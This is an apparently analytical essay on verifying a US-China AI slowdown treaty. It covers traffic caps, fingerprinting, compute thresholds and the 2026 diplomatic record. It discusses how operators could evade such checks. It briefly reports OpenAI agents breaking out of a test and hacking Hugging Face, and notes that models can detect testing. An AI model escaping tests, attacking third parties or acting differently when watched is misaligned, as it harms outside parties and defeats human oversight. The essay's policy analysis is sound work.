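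Smuggling could wreck such a deal even if both governments wanted it. Kokotajlo points out that if the Chinese government does not know where its companies' smuggled chips are, it cannot prove they are not in a secret project. He therefore favors either properly enforcing American export controls or repealing them.

Inspectors who missed 1.5% of a country's chips could miss the training of a frontier model. If the country had two million chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, they would have failed to find 30,000. Running at 40% of their rated speed, those chips could perform nearly 10²⁶ operations in three months. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than that to train.

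The AI Futures Project answers that a hidden project would also need chips for experiments and for running its AI researchers, so it would take more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a hidden project could build superintelligence in two years should expect the big, open projects to need only months if there is no deal. This is a good reply to someone who prefers no deal, but it does not show that a hidden project would be slow. Plan A would also help hidden projects by publishing everyone else's research.

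A hidden site with 30,000 chips would use roughly 40 megawatts, as much as a small town, and give off nearly all of it as heat, which is hard to hide in open country. In one of the AI Futures Project's scenarios, China builds its secret data centre underneath a hydroelectric power station. The history of nuclear inspections shows the risk of relying on governments to declare their sites. Until 1991, inspectors mainly checked declared sites, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared.

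### Working out what the chips are doing

Training a model requires far more network traffic between groups of chips in a data centre than answering users does. During training, the groups work on copies of one model and must keep exchanging corrections to its weights. Groups that answer users work almost independently. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that each group must send and receive about 100 billion bytes a second to train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, but only about a million to answer users. An inspector could therefore cap traffic between groups at a level that allows them to answer users but makes training impractically slow.

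They tried this on two machines with two Nvidia chips each. Training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic a second, while generating text, images and video produced less than one megabyte a second, apart from a burst when a model was loading. They then tried to cheat with DiLoCo, a training method in which each machine works alone for 500 steps before comparing results. This cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, and the time needed to send it at one megabyte a second from nearly four months to 28 hours.

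DiLoCo would help much less with a big model. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, the 500 training steps between exchanges would take under an hour and a half, but one full exchange would take about two weeks at one megabyte a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the cap resists basic attempts to evade it, but they tested only four chips. The owner of the machines would run the monitoring software, so a real system would need protection against tampering. Better methods of low-traffic training could also defeat the cap.

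A more serious weakness is that some dangerous work looks harmless. An AI agent doing AI research may produce the same traffic as one answering customers' questions. A traffic cap could show that nobody was training a huge model across many machines, but it could not rule out automated AI research, which Plan A would ban.

To check a limit on AI development, inspectors would need to know what a data centre's chips were working on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a design in which devices on every cable into and out of a data centre compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of all the data that passes. An auditor can later choose some fingerprints and demand the data behind them. If the operator has altered the data, it will not match the recorded fingerprints. Computers in a sealed facility then check whether the work was allowed.

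The auditor could check a random sample of the batches instead of all of them. If a fraction *f* of the batches involves forbidden work and the auditor picks *k* at random, the chance of missing all of it is (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 1% of the batches forbidden, 300 checks would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. This assumes the sealed facility can recognise forbidden work. An operator might also smuggle information out through the exact timing of messages, which fingerprints do not record, so the design includes a separate device to block such channels.

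Baker and colleagues (2025) find that states could eventually use six largely independent ways of verifying rules on large-scale AI, including security features inside chips and monitoring devices attached to them. Having several methods matters because one side might find a flaw in any one of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the equipment for Plan A would take one to two years to get ready. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre. American companies already spend far more than that on AI.

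These checks would not work well for AI that runs outside data centres. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons. A treaty could limit the training of a model that designs drones but leave inspectors with no way to check the software in the drones.

### What inspectors would learn

Inspections could reveal where a country's data centres are, how its companies train models and what people ask those models. Fear of revealing where sites are helped defeat the Baruch Plan in 1946, but this is less of a concern for AI because big data centres are already visible from space. Training methods are more sensitive because a visiting engineer could learn a good idea and use it at home.

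The simplest way to protect confidential data is to collect less of it. Checking a traffic cap requires recording only how much data moves, not what it contains. Under the fingerprinting design, a company keeps its data unless an auditor asks for it, and even then the auditor learns only whether the sealed facility found a breach. Both countries would have to trust that facility, though, and either might suspect the other of hiding a backdoor in it.

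Plan A would abolish most company secrets, though model weights would stay private. If research data centres publish their logs, rival companies and foreign scientists can spot a dangerous experiment as soon as it starts, without waiting for a monthly inspection. The United States would keep its lead in chips but lose its lead in methods, which Kokotajlo calls a serious concession to China and part of the reason China might accept.

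Users would get less protection. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, points out that most AI use would pass through equipment that lets governments read it. Plan A's limits would allow the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide to run with a firm promise to keep no record of users' conversations, 100 million with a weaker promise, and up to 100 billion with no promise. If those limits were all reached, about a thousandth of the world's AI computing capacity would come with either promise. A reply from the plan's side says the plan would still work with a much larger private share. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats users' privacy as a central design aim, but a government that controlled the equipment could remove that protection and keep the rest of the system.

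### Punishing a breach

Most treaties rely on protests, sanctions and the threat to withdraw. These may be too slow if one side starts an intelligence explosion, so Plan A adds "mutually assured compute destruction". New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The countries would also build new data centres where the rival could attack them without striking the owner's homeland, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new chips and return both countries to roughly where they had started.

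This is meant to solve a problem the plan itself creates. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 as in 2030, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors who needed a few days to be sure of a breach might be too late.

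The other side might also choose not to destroy what was built under the deal if its rival broke it. By Forethought's figures, the United States would hold 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%. If the United States broke the deal then and both countries lost everything built under it, they would be left with older chips in storage, of which the United States would have 80% and China 8%. China would have wrecked its own economy and fallen further behind. Fear of retaliation, which deters nuclear powers from attacking each other, would here discourage China from punishing the violation.

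Kokotajlo replies that destroying chips should have a high cost, because nobody should do it over a tariff. He argues that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would still act, and that if it was not that frightened, the risk was probably lower. This overestimates governments' judgement. The danger is that an American company makes a persuasive but mistaken argument that its AI is safe, and Kokotajlo admits that his greatest worry is regulators approving something dangerous.

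Smaller disputes would also be a problem. In the scenario for 2031, a Chinese company develops AI that keeps learning while it works, American regulators want it banned, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until both agree to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a treaty should provide a procedure for such cases, and that without one neither country would let its economy depend on a rival's decisions. If the procedure included a tie-breaking vote, the side that expected to lose that vote would find the procedure hard to accept. Kokotajlo's side replies that even unstructured bargaining would be better than the present situation. That is true, but it gives Washington and Beijing little reason to sign.

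Forethought suggests freezing the construction of chips and data centres and letting software improve slowly instead. If the agreement collapsed, AI progress would then be less explosive, because new factories take years to build. The drawback is that nobody can undo advances in algorithms. Kokotajlo thinks this could be a good alternative, though he would rather have spare chips, which could be used for safer but less efficient kinds of AI. Starting with the freeze seems wiser, because governments could lift it later but would find it very hard to destroy data centres their economies had come to depend on.

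### How fast a compute limit goes out of date

Many proposed limits use training compute because it is a single number that an inspector can estimate from the number of chips and how long they ran. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models above 10²⁶. Kaplan's figures suggest that these thresholds can miss important models. Some Claude models that advanced the frontier were trained with under 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders had usually overestimated their training compute. All of these models would have been legal under the 10²⁷ limit in MacAskill's draft treaty for a shared project.

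Limits also weaken with time. If efficiency keeps improving about sixfold a year, a developer can get the same result with much less compute.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same result | H100s needed for a three-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,500 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

To hold ability constant, the parties would have to lower the limit by about 14% every month. Inspectors can find 32,500 chips much more easily than 150, which would fit in one room. The traffic cap would also fail, because a group of 72 H100s could do the job in about six months without exchanging data with any other group.

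A treaty that also restricted research would slow these efficiency gains. If efficiency only doubled each year, the same work would still take 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations after three years, or about 4,000 chips running for three months. This is the best argument for including research in MIRI's treaty, but research is much harder to inspect than chips. Astral Codex Ten gives more efficient training as one reason why Plan A should finish within a few decades, before dangerous AI can run on a university's computers.

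A limit on single training runs also doesn't restrict what developers do with a finished model. A company could obey it and still use a million copies of the model for AI research. Capping all the computing power a company uses for research would cover this, and so would limiting models' abilities directly. But a regulator can measure a model's abilities only after the model is trained, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so measuring it is still worthwhile as one check among several.

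### Could the leader slow down first?

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. The letter assumes that no company or country will slow down alone, and therefore that China must eventually take part. The request was modest but sensible, since no agreement can work without equipment that takes a year or more to build.

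Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among American developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. OpenAI did pause parts of its frontier development that summer, after its agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It still released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer".

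A law could bind all American AI companies. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

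An American law would not bind Chinese companies, so Amodei's plan depends on the United States being far enough ahead to wait without losing its lead. A lead of four to nine months would survive one wait of 60 to 90 days. If the wait applied twice a year and stopped all progress, the lead would shrink by four to six months a year and could be gone in anything from eight months to a little over two years. The actual loss would be smaller, because companies could do other useful work while they waited.

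David Sacks, by then an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The charge is about competition among American companies and doesn't depend on any particular assumption about China. But Sacks defines winning as the world running on American technology, so by that definition any delay risks losing customers to Chinese models. Suspicion is reasonable when the leading company proposes the rules, since compliance costs hurt smaller competitors most. But the waiting period is a poor example of regulatory capture because it would first restrict whichever company had the strongest model, which in December was Anthropic.

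Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and approach China afterwards. One of his tentative ideas is to make companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which now take up perhaps half. He guesses this would slow progress by 25–50%. He expects China to gain only a little, because he thinks much of its progress comes from copying, spying on or distilling American work.

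Suppose American progress fell to half its normal speed, and a share *d* of Chinese progress depended on American progress. China's speed would fall to 1 − *d*/2 of normal, and a six-month American lead would last 12/(1 − *d*) months. The lead would last one year if none of China's progress depended on American progress, two years if half did, and five years if four-fifths did. The United States could estimate *d* by slowing down for a few months and watching whether China slowed too, but the result would be hard to interpret because estimates of the gap between the two countries vary widely.

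## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

By early December 2026, Washington and Beijing had made no binding agreement on AI. They had issued a few political statements, which put a government's reputation at stake but create no legal duties, and had made several plans to talk.

### Before 2026

In November 2023 the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They acknowledged that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm and promised to keep cooperating on the risks, but accepted no limits. On the second day a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed to work with companies on testing models before release.

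American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement, and they did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in nearly the same words. Neither gave up much by agreeing, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision, and they did not agree on a way to verify it.

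### Beijing in May, Washington in September

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, where he and Xi Jinping agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said the meeting had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. But *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists hosted by Stanford University, called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain. The talks on AI began four months after the visit.

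The current AI talks began as part of trade negotiations. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Chip export controls were not on the agenda. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. China's commerce ministry called them the two sides' first dialogue on AI, although they had already discussed AI in Geneva.

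Xi arrived in Washington three days later. He said AI should always remain under human control, while Trump posted that he wanted to keep it "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has the full Chinese list. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions.

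| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). This term is not in the Chinese list, and a foreign ministry spokesman was still using "artificial intelligence" two days later, according to Xinhua.

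The difference probably does no harm while both governments mean AI in general, but it could matter if they ever wrote rules for the channel. An American official who wanted to keep an incident quiet could use the word's usual, narrower meaning to argue that the rules did not apply because an ordinary model had caused it.

The two accounts agree on the substance, though there is little of it. The Chinese list says the planned tariff cuts would cover $30 billion of trade in each direction, but its AI item gives only the month of the next meeting. The two armed forces also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", without connecting it to AI.

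### Who answers the phone?

Some people compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The June 1963 memorandum that set up the hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union specified the equipment and the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. In 1971 the two countries also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

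The AI channel has no such published details. Bessent wants each government to warn the other quickly when one of its own country's models causes a serious incident. But neither government has said publicly who would run the channel or what an alert would lead to, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant an alert.

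Chinese commentators saw the same gaps. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations who said there was very little time in September, so the two sides planned to take up specifics in November. It proposes that they first define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what should happen if a country failed to report one. The last item is the most ambitious, because a penalty for not reporting would make it obligatory to use the telephone line.

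Recent incidents show how hard it would be to define what the two governments should report to each other. Most people would call the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face a serious incident, but it is not obvious that Beijing needed to know. The encryption weaknesses that AI companies found later in the year are a harder case. They could affect both Chinese and American systems, but a government that reported the details to its main rival would give up a valuable means of spying.

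The content of an alert matters as much as the decision to send one. Suppose AI agents on a Chinese company's computers break into American hospitals, and Washington thinks an attack and an accident equally likely. Beijing then sends a message saying it was an accident. If Beijing would send that message after 90% of real accidents, but also as a cover story after 30% of attacks, the chance that this was an attack falls from 50% to 25%. If the message had to include computer logs, and Beijing could still send it after 90% of accidents but could fake the logs convincingly after only 5% of attacks, the chance of an attack would fall to about 5%.

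Silence would also be informative. With the first set of numbers, the chance of an attack would rise to about 88% if no message came. A channel that one side did not use could therefore be more dangerous than no channel, because the other side would take the silence as evidence of an attack. There is some precedent for a channel going unused. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, although the two ministries had had a direct line for years.

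### Did the November exchange take place?

It is not clear that the dialogue has met. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department, which she did not name (Wallstreetcn, 2026).

On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. In a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences.

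Two weeks later, after the summit, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in the Chinese business magazine Caixin that the two sides discuss what developers must do before they release a system. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the exchange as due in November. By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced that a separate meeting had taken place. Officials may have met quietly, or may count the conversations in Shenzhen as the exchange. Either would narrowly meet the promise, but outsiders still wouldn't know whether the channel now has rules.

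### Humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

The next day, back at the White House, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set safety rules for AI together, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026). He could want rules with one rival while still rejecting worldwide regulation. But neither government has published any such rules, and Trump may have been describing a hope or a friendly conversation.

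Bessent was more specific. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the understanding in several ways in a television interview the same day. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

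The first of these would require a person to take part in each decision to shoot, even for a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. The last would let a general order an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets, because a human would have launched the operation. "Involved" is also a weak word, since an officer who approves a list of 200 targets in a minute is involved in all of them.

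The two armed forces may not share a definition. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not always require a person to approve each shot. In United Nations talks, China has supported banning only a narrow class of autonomous weapons, such as those that nobody can stop once started. Most weapons either country is likely to build would fall outside that class.

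It is also unclear whether China has confirmed the understanding in its own words, since the detailed public account comes from Bessent. Xi's calls for human control are compatible with the understanding, but they concern AI in general and contain no promise about military operations. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. The 2024 nuclear statement was narrower but firmer, because both governments published it.

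A clear version would still be useful, because if each country believed that the other's machines could start a war by themselves, commanders would have a reason to strike sooner in a crisis. Even an unverifiable promise might discourage officials from proposing such systems, and critics inside each government could cite it. It would not restrict the models themselves. In the same interview, Bessent described the understanding as separate from the competition and argued that American laboratories must keep their lead.

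### China's alternative

Beijing has also proposed its own forum. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered there. Li presented it as a way to coordinate rules and technical standards and to help poorer countries use AI. Xi also promoted it at a regional summit that autumn.

American policy makes US support for such a body unlikely. Three days before Li's speech, the White House had published its AI Action Plan, which directed officials to counter Chinese influence in international organisations that govern AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen were consistent with that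 position.

At the 2026 conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). It also reports that Chinese commentators credited this success with persuading Washington to negotiate. This explanation favors Beijing, and it is hard to test because American AI executives were asking for a slowdown at about the same time, which may also have influenced Washington.

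An organisation without the United States could not restrain the leading developer, but it might shape the standards that many countries adopt and win China more customers. Washington therefore has commercial reasons to oppose it, as well as objections to global regulation. China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, but other governments would have reason to doubt the neutrality of a body based in Shanghai, much as they would with an "Intelsat for AGI" that had an American majority.

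### Talk and restraint

| Date | Outcome | Form | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Political statement by many countries | Nothing |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | One meeting | Nothing |
| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons | Political statement, published by both | The use of AI in nuclear decisions |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue | Plan to talk, published by both | Nothing |
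| September 2026 | Incident channel | Agreement to set one up, published by both | Nothing, though rules could require disclosure |
| September 2026 | Military crisis memorandum | Promise to conclude one | Nothing specific to AI |
| November 2026 | Humans in military decisions | Understanding described by Bessent | Some military uses of AI, if both sides accept it |
| November 2026 | Joint safety rules | Trump's statement | Nothing published |

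None of these commitments limits which models either country may train, which chips it may use or how fast it may automate AI research. None clearly requires a government or company to disclose anything, or allows inspectors into data centres. Both countries could keep every promise in the table and still develop superintelligence as fast as they can.

Supporters of the talks would say that this is the wrong test for a first year. Analysts cited by CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in Washington but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Limits also need groundwork, because inspectors cannot enforce a rule against dangerous models until both governments agree on what makes a model dangerous. Exchanging test methods is an easy way to start. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)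 covered an October discussion of such practical steps at Brookings.

The Cold War offers some support. The superpowers signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks after they agreed on the hotline. But they had been negotiating over tests since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both of them into wanting results. That fear probably had a stronger influence on the hotline than the hotline had on the treaty.

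Talks could instead take the place of limits. A leader can use a dialogue to assure frightened voters that the government is dealing with the problem, then refuse anything that would slow domestic companies. Trump came close to this in September, when he agreed to the alert channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Talks are also easy to stop. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control discussions over American weapons sales to Taiwan, and a new dispute over chips could halt the AI dialogue too.

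In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University gave a simpler reason for the lack of progress. She said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. If she is right, cancelling the dialogue would not produce a treaty, and the talks are worth keeping even if they achieve little.

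The record so far fits the pessimistic view somewhat better, because the promises became broader between September and November but still lacked details. A few inexpensive steps would change that, such as naming the offices at each end of the channel, publishing a list of incidents that require an alert, or paying engineers from both countries to test verification equipment together. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they may settle the tariff cuts.
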